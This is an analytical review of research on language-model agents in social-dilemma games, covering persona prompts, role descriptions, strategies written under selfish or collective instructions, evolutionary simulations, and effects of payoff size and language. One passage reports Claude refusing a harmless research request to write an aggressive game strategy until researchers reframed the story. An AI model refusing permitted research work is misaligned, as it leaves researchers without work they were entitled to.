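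Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most games, even though at least five of the characters were written to be self-interested. They did so at two settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Gemma 3 12B and the small Gemma 4 model varied more, sometimes copying the opponent's last move and sometimes refusing to cooperate again after a betrayal.

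The characters made some difference. Those the researchers classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most reliably, while the self-interested and "analytical" ones exploited the opponent most often. The analytical group contains only two characters, a detached thinker and a gambler, so its result is based on 16 games.

Leon and colleagues report no games without a persona, so we can't tell how far any character moved a model from its default. The opponent, GPT-4.1 Mini, may also have hidden differences between characters. It was friendly and usually split, and a distrustful character has little reason to retaliate if it is never betrayed. Even so, the contrast with the Big Five experiment is large. GPT-4o never cooperated when a prompt told it that it strongly prioritized self-interest, while Phi-4 mostly kept cooperating as various selfish and suspicious characters. The experiments differ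 in their models, language and conversation between rounds. They also differ in their personas, and a salesman concerned with his own earnings might still keep a profitable partnership going.

### Roles and payoff tables

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether agents follow their assigned role or their payoffs when the two conflict. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly, or whether to buy cheap or green products. They varied whether the agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. The role names stayed in every version.

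The researchers measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. In 41 scenarios, everyone making the environmentally friendly choice was an equilibrium. In the other 12, everyone making the harmful choice was an equilibrium instead.

Agents with role descriptions almost never reached an equilibrium in those 12 scenarios, even when they could see the full payoff table. Agents without role descriptions also almost never reached one unless they could see the payoffs. The next table shows the results without role descriptions.

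| Model | Harmful equilibrium, payoffs shown | Green equilibrium, payoffs hidden | Green equilibrium, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 96% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 96% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 98% | 93% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that a role description makes agents ignore their incentives and that only the Qwen models respond to payoffs when it is removed. The role description clearly mattered for Qwen. The model also mattered, since Llama hardly changed under any condition.

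Without role descriptions, the larger Qwen model's groups reached the green equilibrium in only 17% of runs in the green scenarios, although agents that simply followed their payoffs should have chosen green. Perhaps the model struggled with a table of 64 numbers, a difficulty that Manoranjan and Gaikwad mention. Or it may have leaned towards the harmful choice whatever the table showed. The prompt without role descriptions told agents to act strategically, which a model could take as a hint to be selfish, so the experiment may have replaced one attitude with another.

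The measure also doesn't show what individual agents did. A group reaches the harmful equilibrium only if all four members make the matching choice. If each did so independently half the time, the group would reach it in about 6% of runs. If the activist always campaigned, as its description suggests, the group would never reach it, even if the industrialist, the government and the citizen followed their payoffs every time. A rate near zero therefore doesn't show that every agent acted against its incentives.

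The researchers also tried seven wordings of the role descriptions in each scenario without changing the payoffs. On average, the wordings produced 2.2 to 2.4 different kinds of outcome per scenario, with no significant difference between the models. Two prompts that both assign a role can therefore produce different results.

### Whether ambiguity explains the difference

In an earlier working paper on the ultimatum experiment, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) proposed that "personality matters when incentives are ambiguous" and matters less when they are clear. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have argued that personality predicts behaviour poorly in "strong" situations, which leave little doubt about what to do. A responder who must choose between €8 and nothing has a clear incentive to accept. A proposer has to weigh a larger share against the risk of rejection, which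 leaves more room for a persona to affect the choice.

The term "ambiguous" needs a clearer definition, because the proposer's prompt also stated every payoff. The proposer doesn't know how the other player will react, but Ferraz and colleagues expect strong persona effects in the dictator game too, where the recipient can't react and a dictator who keeps €40 is certain to get it. If that choice counts as ambiguous, the word must mean something like a conflict between money and fairness, which a responder also faces when deciding whether to punish a greedy offer.

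Ferraz and colleagues also ran a test that weakens their own explanation. They rewrote the personas for five of the models to spell out what each attitude meant in the responder's position. The most selfish responder now read that taking €8 was better than taking nothing, and the fairest one that it felt compelled to act against unfair treatment. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46. The payoffs were as clear as before, so clear payoffs alone can't have been what stopped the original personas from working. (The new personas did make responders less like people, whose acceptance falls as selfishness rises.)

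Each of the original descriptions pointed a proposer clearly to one of the two offers but gave a responder little guidance. A ruthless person might take the €8 or reject it out of spite. A person who "rarely" harms others might accept so that the proposer doesn't lose €32.

The Big Five experiment is also evidence against the simple form of the rule. Its prompts gave the payoffs and an explicit goal, yet one sentence about self-interest still reduced cooperation to 0% in GPT-4o and GPT-5. A defender could fairly reply that incentives in a repeated game are ambiguous because the best move depends on an unknown opponent. But that would make nearly every repeated social dilemma ambiguous, and the rule would then be of little use for predicting in which of them personas can affect cooperation.

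Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied the clarity of the payoffs directly, and their result contradicts the rule, which predicts a larger effect when payoffs are hidden. With payoffs hidden, removing the role descriptions made almost no difference in the 12 harmful scenarios, but with payoffs shown, it changed the larger Qwen model's equilibrium rate by about 90 points. The descriptions probably mattered little without a payoff table because the story and role names already led the models to green choices.

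A better explanation for these studies is that a persona changes behaviour when its text clearly implies a move the model wouldn't otherwise make. This would account for the large effect of low agreeableness and the small effect of high agreeableness, for the responders who reacted only when the persona spelled out what to do, and for Phi-4's steady cooperation when playing characters whose histories don't settle the choice. But this explanation was formed after the fact, and it doesn't account for how readily each model follows a persona, which differed even between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It also can't explain why some one-line personas have the opposite of their intended effect.

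## Models that write strategies under selfish and collective instructions

In the persona experiments, a model read the state of the game and chose its next move. In other studies, a model wrote its whole strategy before play, under an instruction such as "selfish", and a computer program carried it out. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for the prisoner's dilemma. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to groups of up to 256 agents.

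The 2026 experiment gives each of three models the same two instructions, selfish and collective, so it allows a direct comparison of model and prompt. The instruction accounts for most of the variation in cooperation, but only because half of the strategies come from each instruction. If 95% of the agents had the collective instruction, the model would account for more of the variation.

### From an instruction to a program

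The model first receives the rules of the game, then a prompt to design a strategy with a given attitude. The strategy must say exactly when to cooperate, cover the first and last rounds, and "clearly align" with the attitude's mindset. After a second prompt, the same model turns its description into Python code. If the code crashes, the model rewrites it from the same description. Code that runs but follows poor logic is kept, because it reflects what the model would really produce.

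Willis and colleagues give several reasons for having models write strategies instead of choosing each move. Earlier research had found that models often choose single moves badly and can even fail to detect that an opponent is copying them. A written strategy also lets people inspect an agent before they deploy it. And researchers query the model only to write the strategy, not in every round, which makes games with hundreds of agents practical. But the resulting program can react to other players only in ways the model wrote into it.

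The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort. Each attitude had four wordings, so that the result would not depend on a single word. The collective wordings were "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and the selfish ones were "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish". Each model wrote 128 strategies per word in each game, or 512 per attitude in each game. The three models wrote 9,216 strategies in total.

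In all three games, agents choose to cooperate or defect in each of 20 rounds. They can't communicate, and after each round they learn only how many others cooperated.

- In the public goods game, the group doubles each contribution and shares it equally.
- In the collective-risk game, every agent receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. An agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit either way.
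- In the common pool game, agents harvest a shared stock that regrows. Defectors take twice as much as cooperators, and a single round in which everyone defects destroys a full stock for good.

Willis and colleagues print the public goods program closest to the average of each set. Claude's collective program starts by cooperating and continues whenever at least half of the others cooperated in the previous round. It still cooperates a quarter of the time when almost nobody else does. GPT's selfish program starts by defecting. It cooperates only after at least half of the others have cooperated for two rounds in a row, and it defects permanently after two consecutive rounds with little cooperation. Four copies of this program would never cooperate, because each would face three defectors in both of the first two rounds.

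### How much the attitude accounts for

Willis and colleagues measured cooperation by running every program in a four-player, seven-round game against every possible sequence of play by the other three players. Between zero and three opponents can cooperate in each round, so the number of possible histories quadruples each round, from one before round one to 4,096 before round seven. The cooperation rate is the average over all 5,461 histories.

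The published results don't include a breakdown of the variance, but one can be calculated from the average rates. In the public goods game, the collective strategies average 58% and the selfish ones 10.3%, each 23.833 points from the overall average of 34.2%. The sum of squares for attitude, over the six combinations of model and attitude, is therefore 6 × 23.833² = 3,408. Claude and GPT both average 38% and Gemini 26.5%, which gives a sum of squares of 176 for the model. The total is 3,971, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 386. The table gives the published rates and the calculated shares for all three games.

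| Game | Claude (collective / selfish) | Gemini (collective / selfish) | GPT (collective / selfish) | Attitude's share | Model's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 68% / 8% | 39% / 14% | 67% / 9% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Collective risk | 79% / 19% | 70% / 22% | 91% / 24% | 96% | 3% | 2% |
| Common pool | 51% / 28% | 33% / 12% | 67% / 15% | 68% | 19% | 13% |

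The attitude has the largest share in every game, which is unsurprising because the two attitudes are near-opposites and the prompt asks the model to follow them closely. The three models are all fairly small and inexpensive, and a wider selection might have differed more. Without a neutral condition, the rates also don't show whether the selfish instruction lowered cooperation from a high default or the collective one raised it from a low default.

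In the public goods game, most of the interaction between model and attitude (selfish or collective) comes from Gemini. Switching between the two attitudes changes its cooperation rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 60 for Claude and 58 for GPT. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies typically cooperate if at least one of the three other players cooperated in the previous round, while Gemini's are closer to requiring that all three did.

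The measure weights the last round heavily, because 75% of the histories lead up to it. Selfish strategies from every model nearly always defect in that round. In earlier rounds of the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperate far more than Claude's or GPT's, but the last round lowers their overall rate to 14%. Gemini's collective strategies, unlike the other models', also tend to defect in the last round of this game, which lowers their rate to 39%. Counting all seven rounds equally would probably raise both rates, but it isn't clear whether the attitude's share would rise or fall.

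The wording of the attitude also matters. In the public goods game, strategies written under "altruistic" differed from the selfish ones 1.8 to 2.9 times as much as strategies written under "collective" did. In the common pool game, all three models' "collective" strategies resembled the selfish set more than the "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" ones. An experiment that used only the word "collective" would have found a weaker effect of attitude in that game.

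### Differences between single strategies

These shares describe averages of 512 strategies, and single strategies vary a great deal around them. Willis and colleagues record each program's response to every history as a long list of numbers. They then compare the distance between the centres of a model's collective and selfish sets with the typical distance of a strategy from the centre of its own set. If Δ is the ratio of these two distances, the attitude's share of the variation among one model's strategies is

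Δ² / (Δ² + 4).

This formula holds because the two sets are the same size, so the overall centre lies midway between their centres. It gives the following shares for the published values of Δ.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 17% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 45% | 50% | 33% |

So even within one model, the attitude accounts for at most half of the differences between individual strategies. The rest comes from the choice of synonym and from chance variation each time the model writes a strategy. These figures cover how a program responds to each history, including whom it punishes and when, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares for average cooperation. Still, the attitude is likely to predict a single deployed agent's behaviour much less well than one would expect from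 the 86% figure.

### When nearly all agents get the same instruction

The figure of 86% also assumes that half of the strategies are selfish. Suppose instead that a share p of the agents have the collective instruction and that the three models are equally common. In the public goods game, the average rates for the two attitudes differ by 47.7 points, so the variance due to attitude is

p(1 − p) × 47.7².

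The variance among the three models' rates is 181 under the collective instruction and only 7 under the selfish one. The differences between models within an attitude therefore contribute

181p + 7(1 − p).

| Agents with the collective instruction | Attitude's share | Share of differences between models within an attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 13% |
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 80% | 71% | 29% |
| 92% | 50% | 50% |
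| 95% | 39% | 61% |
| 99% | 11% | 89% |

(The last column combines the model's main effect with the interaction.)

All rows use the same six cooperation rates and differ only in the mix of instructions. The attitude's share falls as more agents become collective, but it hardly changes when nearly all are selfish. This is because the three models cooperate at similar rates when selfish (8% to 14%) but differ by up to 29 points when collective.

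If nearly all of a company's agents had a cooperative instruction, most of the remaining differences between them would therefore come from the model. But changing every agent's instruction from collective to selfish would still reduce average cooperation by 48 points, more than any change of model could.

### What groups of these agents earn

The researchers also put strategies from one model together in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 and varied the proportion of collective agents. They report welfare, the group's total earnings scaled from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

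In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every agent was selfish, largely because its selfish strategies were much more likely to start by cooperating. Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed once only about 40% of agents were collective, and GPT's selfish-majority groups earned close to the lowest possible total. Gemini wrote the least cooperative collective strategies for this game but was the safest model under selfish instructions.

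In the collective-risk game, groups from all three models earned the most when about half of their agents were collective. Groups with more collective agents contributed more than the threshold required. Claude's groups reached high welfare with about 40% collective agents, GPT's with about 45% and Gemini's with about 50%.

In the common pool game, the best model depended on group size. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, Gemini reached only about 50% welfare even when every agent had a collective attitude, while Claude's and GPT's collective groups did well at every size. A ranking of the three models based on small groups would therefore not hold in a large deployment.

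### When users copy better-earning agents

The models and instructions in use may not stay the same, because people tend to copy whatever works. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the six combinations of model and attitude. In each generation, the agents play at least four games in randomly formed groups. Every user then compares earnings with one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. If the other user earned d more, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of copying is

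1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

The number β sets how strongly earnings affect the choice. In the main simulations β is 1, so a user has a 50% chance of copying a peer who earned the same and a 55% chance of copying one who earned 0.2 more. Users also have a small chance of changing model or attitude at random. Any user who changes model or attitude draws a new program from the matching set.

Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and the researchers repeated it 100 times. The results below are averages over the last 100 generations.

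| Game | Group size | Collective agents | Most common combination | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) | 15% |

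Selfish agents took over in groups of 64 in all three games, and welfare collapsed. The 23% in the collective-risk game is also a collapse, because welfare would be 24% if nobody contributed. That figure is 24% rather than 0% because the lowest possible total occurs when 31 agents contribute and just miss the threshold. The few remaining contributors therefore left the group slightly worse off than if they had given nothing.

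Part of the difference between small and large groups comes from the payoffs. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half a unit for each unit given in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64, and so loses nearly twice as much per unit in the larger group. An experiment that raised the multiplier along with the group size could separate the effect of group size from the effect of the lower return.

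Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, in which groups that happen to be entirely collective earn so much that others copy their members. Another of their simulations casts some doubt on this. When agents played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings mattered less, yet the proportion of collective agents in groups of four stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common pool game. How the programs respond to one another may matter more. In a group of four, one cooperator makes up a third of what each of the others sees and can lead them to cooperate, whereas hardly any program would react to a single cooperator in a group of 64.

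Users copied one another's choice of model as well as attitude. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users converged on Gemini, split almost evenly between collective (43%) and selfish (41%) instructions. With β at 4, which makes copying depend more on earnings, 87% of users had selfish Gemini agents, and welfare rose to 94%. A population made up mostly of agents given selfish instructions can therefore do very well if the model responds to those instructions with strategies that preserve the shared stock.

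The simulations leave out switching costs, brand loyalty and any reason besides earnings for choosing an agent, so Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. The simulations do avoid the donor game's main ambiguity, because no model rewrites the surviving strategies and the random changes favour no combination. The trend must therefore come from users copying agents that earned more.

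Selection has not favoured selfishness in every study. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks. Their strategies are prompts in English, French or Hindi that change over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every type of network, though its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. Since every agent runs on the same model, selection can act only on the prompt. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game (2026)* evolves written sets of principles for two opposing factions, and after 30 generations the factions scored about equally. Neither result contradicts the collapse in groups of 64. An agent in a two-player game can respond directly to a defector, but an anonymous member of a large group cannot.

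### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

The original prisoner's dilemma study by Willis and colleagues includes a neutral condition, which the group games lack. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each of three prompt styles. The default style describes the game directly. The "Refine" style has the model criticize and rewrite its first strategy. The "Prose" style first presents the dilemma as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, then asks the model to adapt its plan to the game. GPT-4o turned both models' strategies into code, so differences in coding ability could not affect the comparison.

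The neutral strategies played almost exactly like the cooperative ones. In the default style, GPT-4o's neutral and cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds, while its aggressive ones cooperated in 30% or less. In this game, an aggressive instruction therefore changes the models' behavior far more than a cooperative one does. The persona experiments showed a similar asymmetry between low and high agreeableness.

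Claude often refused when an early version of the prose style asked it to write an aggressive strategy towards a fellow academic, such as hiding research findings. The refusals stopped after Willis and colleagues moved the story to commercial engineering. Whether the instruction had any effect therefore depended on both the model's training and the story around the game.

The researchers simulated populations of 12 agents to see which attitude would spread. Every agent plays 1,000 rounds against every other, drawing a new strategy with its attitude for each match. The simulation then copies one agent, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude remains. If all attitudes earned the same, each would win a share of runs equal to its starting share of the population.

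*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), repeats the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The later *Not a Monolith* covers four Chinese models. All three studies used populations that began with equal numbers of agents with each attitude and populations in which eight of the 12 agents were aggressive. In some runs, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won, from the combination of model and prompt style with the lowest rate to the one with the highest.

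| Starting population | Mistakes | Expected by chance | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four newer Claude, Gemini and GPT models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | No | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Equal numbers | Yes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Aggressive majority | No | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Aggressive majority | Yes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

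Without mistakes, the aggressive attitude nearly always did worse than chance, because aggressive agents provoke retaliation while cooperative and neutral agents earn well together. Mistakes reduced the cooperative and neutral agents' advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make it harder to tell deliberate exploitation from an accident, so the other player has less reason to retaliate.

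Models also differ in how well they write aggressive strategies. In the default style, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points per round against its cooperative ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earned 1.42. Both models followed the instruction to be aggressive, but Claude's strategies gained less from it because they defected so readily that their opponents stopped cooperating too. In runs that began with an aggressive majority, aggressive strategies won 66% of the time with GPT-4o and 36% with Claude.

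### Whether the provider matters most

Zúñiga Bolívar calls the provider, rather than the model's generation, "the strongest correlate" of which attitude wins. The published results support this only in part. In the simplest comparison, with the default style, equal starting numbers and no mistakes, aggression won 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The only clear gap was therefore between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other three models, one of which is also Google's. The difference between OpenAI generations was just as large, with 14% for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

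The provider looks more important in averages over every style, starting population and noise setting. Aggressive strategies won 42% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% for Claude and 30% for GPT. But the comparison includes only one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the differences could come from the model version rather than the company.

Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that differences between providers include differences in coding ability, because each company's model converted its own strategies into code. *Not a Monolith* removes this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for all four Chinese models. As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the strategies. Aggression's win rate in the default style changed by at most 4 points, and the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Results between cooperative and neutral strategies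 were less stable, with the more frequent winner changing in five of the 12 combinations of model and style.

Other factors matter more than the model in both studies. Each study has 48 results, one for each combination of four models, three prompt styles, two starting populations and two noise settings, so the variance in how often aggression won can be divided among these factors. The columns marked "beyond chance" show this division after subtracting the rate expected by chance, 33% or 67%, from each result.

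| Source of variation | Claude, Gemini and GPT models | Same, beyond chance | Chinese models | Same, beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 55% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistakes | 19% | 43% | 30% | 63% |
| Prompt style | 10% | 21% | 2% | 5% |
| Model | 6% | 13% | 5% | 10% |
| Interactions | 10% | 22% | 11% | 22% |

The starting population has by far the largest share, but its effect is almost entirely a head start. Among the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, aggression won 32 percentage points more often when it began with two thirds of the agents instead of one third, and chance alone would produce a difference of 33 points. With the head start removed, mistakes have the largest share in both studies.

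The prompt's share is also much smaller than in the public goods game, where the attitude accounted for 86%, but the two figures measure different things. In these populations, the attitude is the outcome, so it can't also be one of the causes in the table. "Prompt style" covers only how the researchers described the game and whether the model revised its work, neither of which tells the model whom to favour.

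Even so, prompt style can strongly affect a particular model. In the default style, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones. After the model criticized and rewrote its strategies, following an instruction to improve them that didn't mention selfishness, the aggressive ones earned 91% as much. In runs that began with an aggressive majority and had no mistakes, this revision raised the share won by aggression from 12% to 59%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the same revision raised that share only from 22% to 28%.

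Prompt style matters more than the model among the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, and less than the model among the Chinese ones. The order reversed when the models changed and the prompts and games stayed the same, though a change in who wrote the code may also have contributed. Both differences could also be partly due to chance. Each result comes from 500 simulated runs, which keeps the simulation's random error small, but all the runs draw on the same 25 strategies per attitude. If a model wrote 25 new strategies, the result could change by more than the simulation's margin of error.

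## One-line personas across languages and payoff sizes

In the strategy-writing experiments, every model cooperated less under selfish instructions than under collective ones. One-line personas can have the opposite effect. In *More at Stake*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 235B cooperated in 7% of its decisions when told "You are cooperative" and in 80% when told "You are selfish". In two other models, the direction of the effect depended on whether the payoffs were ordinary numbers or small fractions, which should make no difference to a player.

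The first version of the study, from January 2026, tested three older models. A revision later that year covers five newer ones, ten payoff sizes, five languages and four persona pairings (both players cooperative, both selfish, or one of each in either order). Each combination was played ten times, for a total of 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each. Both players in a game are copies of the same model, and neither is told the other's persona. An appendix adds a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Huynh and colleagues left out of the main results because Google offered it only as a preview, so others might be unable to repeat the test on the same version.

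### The same game at ten payoff sizes

The prompts come from *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a program for testing language models in games. The prompts use the traditional story of two partners in crime under interrogation. The payoffs are penalties, so lower numbers are better.

| Player's choice | Penalty if the partner cooperates | Penalty if the partner defects |
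|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 10 |
| Defect | 0 | 6 |

Huynh and colleagues multiplied all four numbers by the same constant λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. To see why this should change nothing, suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then costs a player more than defecting by

λ(2q + 10(1 − q)) − λ × 6(1 − q) = λ(4 − 2q).

This is positive for every λ, so defecting is always the better single move. Over ten rounds, λ multiplies every possible total too, so the best strategy against any given partner stays the best. The change amounts to stating the penalties in a different unit. (If a model takes the numbers literally as years in prison, 2,000 and 10,000 years might seem equally bad, but much of the change in behaviour happened at the small end of the scale.)

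Buscemi and colleagues varied how much two players save by both cooperating instead of both defecting. Models on average cooperated more when the saving was larger, which is a reasonable response to incentives. The next table shows what happened when only the unit of the payoffs changed.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% (λ = 1,000) | 65% (λ = 0.1) | 7 |
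| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (λ = 0.25) | 45% (λ = 1) | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% (λ = 100) | 49% (λ = 0.1) | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (λ = 1,000) | 87% (λ = 0.25) | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (λ = 0.01) | 68% (λ = 5) | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (λ = 0.01) | 91% (λ = 2) | 64 |

Ten samples will always differ a little, so some range would appear even if payoff size had no effect. Huynh and colleagues therefore shuffled the payoff sizes among matched games thousands of times. For every model, fewer than 1 in 500 shuffles produced a range as large as the observed one. The researchers also repeated four of the payoff sizes for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its rates changed by at most 4 points.

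Grok's range was even larger on the first move, at 76 points. The players had no history to react to yet, so the payoff numbers in the prompt must have caused the difference.

The newer results don't support the January version's general conclusion that models cooperate more as the stakes rise. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok mostly cooperated more with larger penalties, but Qwen cooperated less. Because the models moved in different directions, their average varies by only 15 points, while the typical model among the main five varies by 25.

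The cause isn't clear. Small fractions rarely appear as payoffs in ordinary text, and models split them into tokens differently from whole numbers. But when Huynh and colleagues wrote the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation changed by only about 1 point. Increasing the penalties tenfold, from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1, changed it by about 10 points.

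### Personas that work in reverse

The persona effect is the cooperation rate of agents told "You are cooperative" minus that of agents told "You are selfish". A positive number means the personas worked as intended. The table gives the effect in percentage points for six of the ten payoff sizes.

| Model | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
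| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −21.1 | −23.2 | +20.6 | +17.9 | +15.8 | +21.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −33.5 | −57.8 | +12.2 | +24.1 | +20.3 | +23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −17.2 | −9.8 | +1.5 | −5.3 | +5.5 | +10.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | −45.4 | −42.8 | −26.3 | −32.3 | −20.6 | −23.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −90.1 | −92.2 | −81.1 | −70.2 | −60.2 | −56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +55.2 | +60.2 | +64.0 | +69.3 | +69.6 | +69.2 |

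The personas had their intended effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when λ was 0.25 or more. At the two smallest payoff sizes, where none of the printed penalties is above 1, they had the opposite effect on both models. They had the opposite effect on Qwen and Grok at every size, and little effect on GPT-5.4 Nano at ordinary payoffs.

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the personas at every payoff size. Huynh and colleagues moved it to the appendix because it was a preview model, not because of its results, but the main text therefore has no model in which the personas worked reliably. Google's two models responded in opposite ways at the smallest payoff sizes. At λ = 0.1, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 60 points relative to the selfish persona in Flash-Lite and lowered it by 58 points in Google's other model.

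Huynh and colleagues make no firm claim about what causes the reversal in Qwen and Grok, but they think the most likely reason is that the story doesn't make clear whom the suspect is cooperating with. A suspect who cooperates with the police betrays the partner, and the game counts that as defection. This explanation fits the 7% well but the 80% less well, because a selfish suspect who wants a short sentence should also betray the partner.

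A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would reverse both personas. If larger numbers were better, a selfish player would cooperate, because cooperating would earn it 2 or 10 and defecting only 0 or 6. A generous player would defect, because defecting would give its partner 6 or 10 and cooperating only 0 or 2. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, suspected Claude 3.5 Haiku of a similar mistake, because it seemed to be maximizing its penalties with Vietnamese prompts and λ = 0.1. The mistake is easy to make, and they rank 10 as the best payoff at one point in their own description of the game.

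If small fractions make this misreading more likely, that would also explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed the personas only at the smallest payoff sizes. The published data aren't enough to decide between the two explanations. Removing the police from the story would test the first, and stating the same game in rewards would test the second.

The prompt alone can't explain the reversal, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was given the same text and did the opposite. Older models also behaved as expected with these prompts. In games Buscemi and colleagues ran in February 2025, agents with the selfish persona exploited those with the cooperative one. When the researchers cast one player as Adolf Hitler and the other as Mahatma Gandhi, the Hitler player always betrayed and the Gandhi player always cooperated.

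### Five languages and an error in two of them

Buscemi and colleagues translated the prompts by machine, and a native speaker edited each one. The Arabic and Chinese versions still contradict themselves, describing the payoffs as penalties but telling the agent to maximize its reward. Huynh and colleagues kept the error in the revision so that their prompts would match the published ones. They therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts and don't attribute differences in cooperation to language alone.

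The table gives each model's average over the ten payoff sizes, calculated from the published rates and accurate to about a point.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 36% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
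| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| Average | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 55% |

The error doesn't affect English, French or Vietnamese, and large differences remain among them. Claude's cooperation rate varies by about 20 points and GPT-5.4 Nano's by 23, while the average over the five models varies by only 5. Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese, the language in which Grok cooperated most.

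The January version reported that agents playing in Arabic and Chinese more often cooperated or defected regardless of what their partner did, and called this "linguistic-cultural priming". Those are also the two languages with the contradictory goal. If the January prompts contained the same error, it could explain the pattern at least as well as culture.

### A comparison that averages over the personas

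Huynh and colleagues also divided up the variation in cooperation among the model, the language and the payoff size.

| Source of variation | Five models | All six models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% | 44.8% |
| Language | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Payoff size | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Model and language together | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Model and payoff size together | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Language and payoff size together | 3.6% | 3.1% |
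| Remainder | 8.7% | 9.5% |

The "together" rows are interactions. On their own, language and payoff size account for only 11% of the variation among the five models, so the model seems to matter most. Payoff size accounts for 5.8%, mostly because of Grok. Without Grok, its share falls to 0.9%, which is not statistically significant, although each of the other four models still responds to payoff size.

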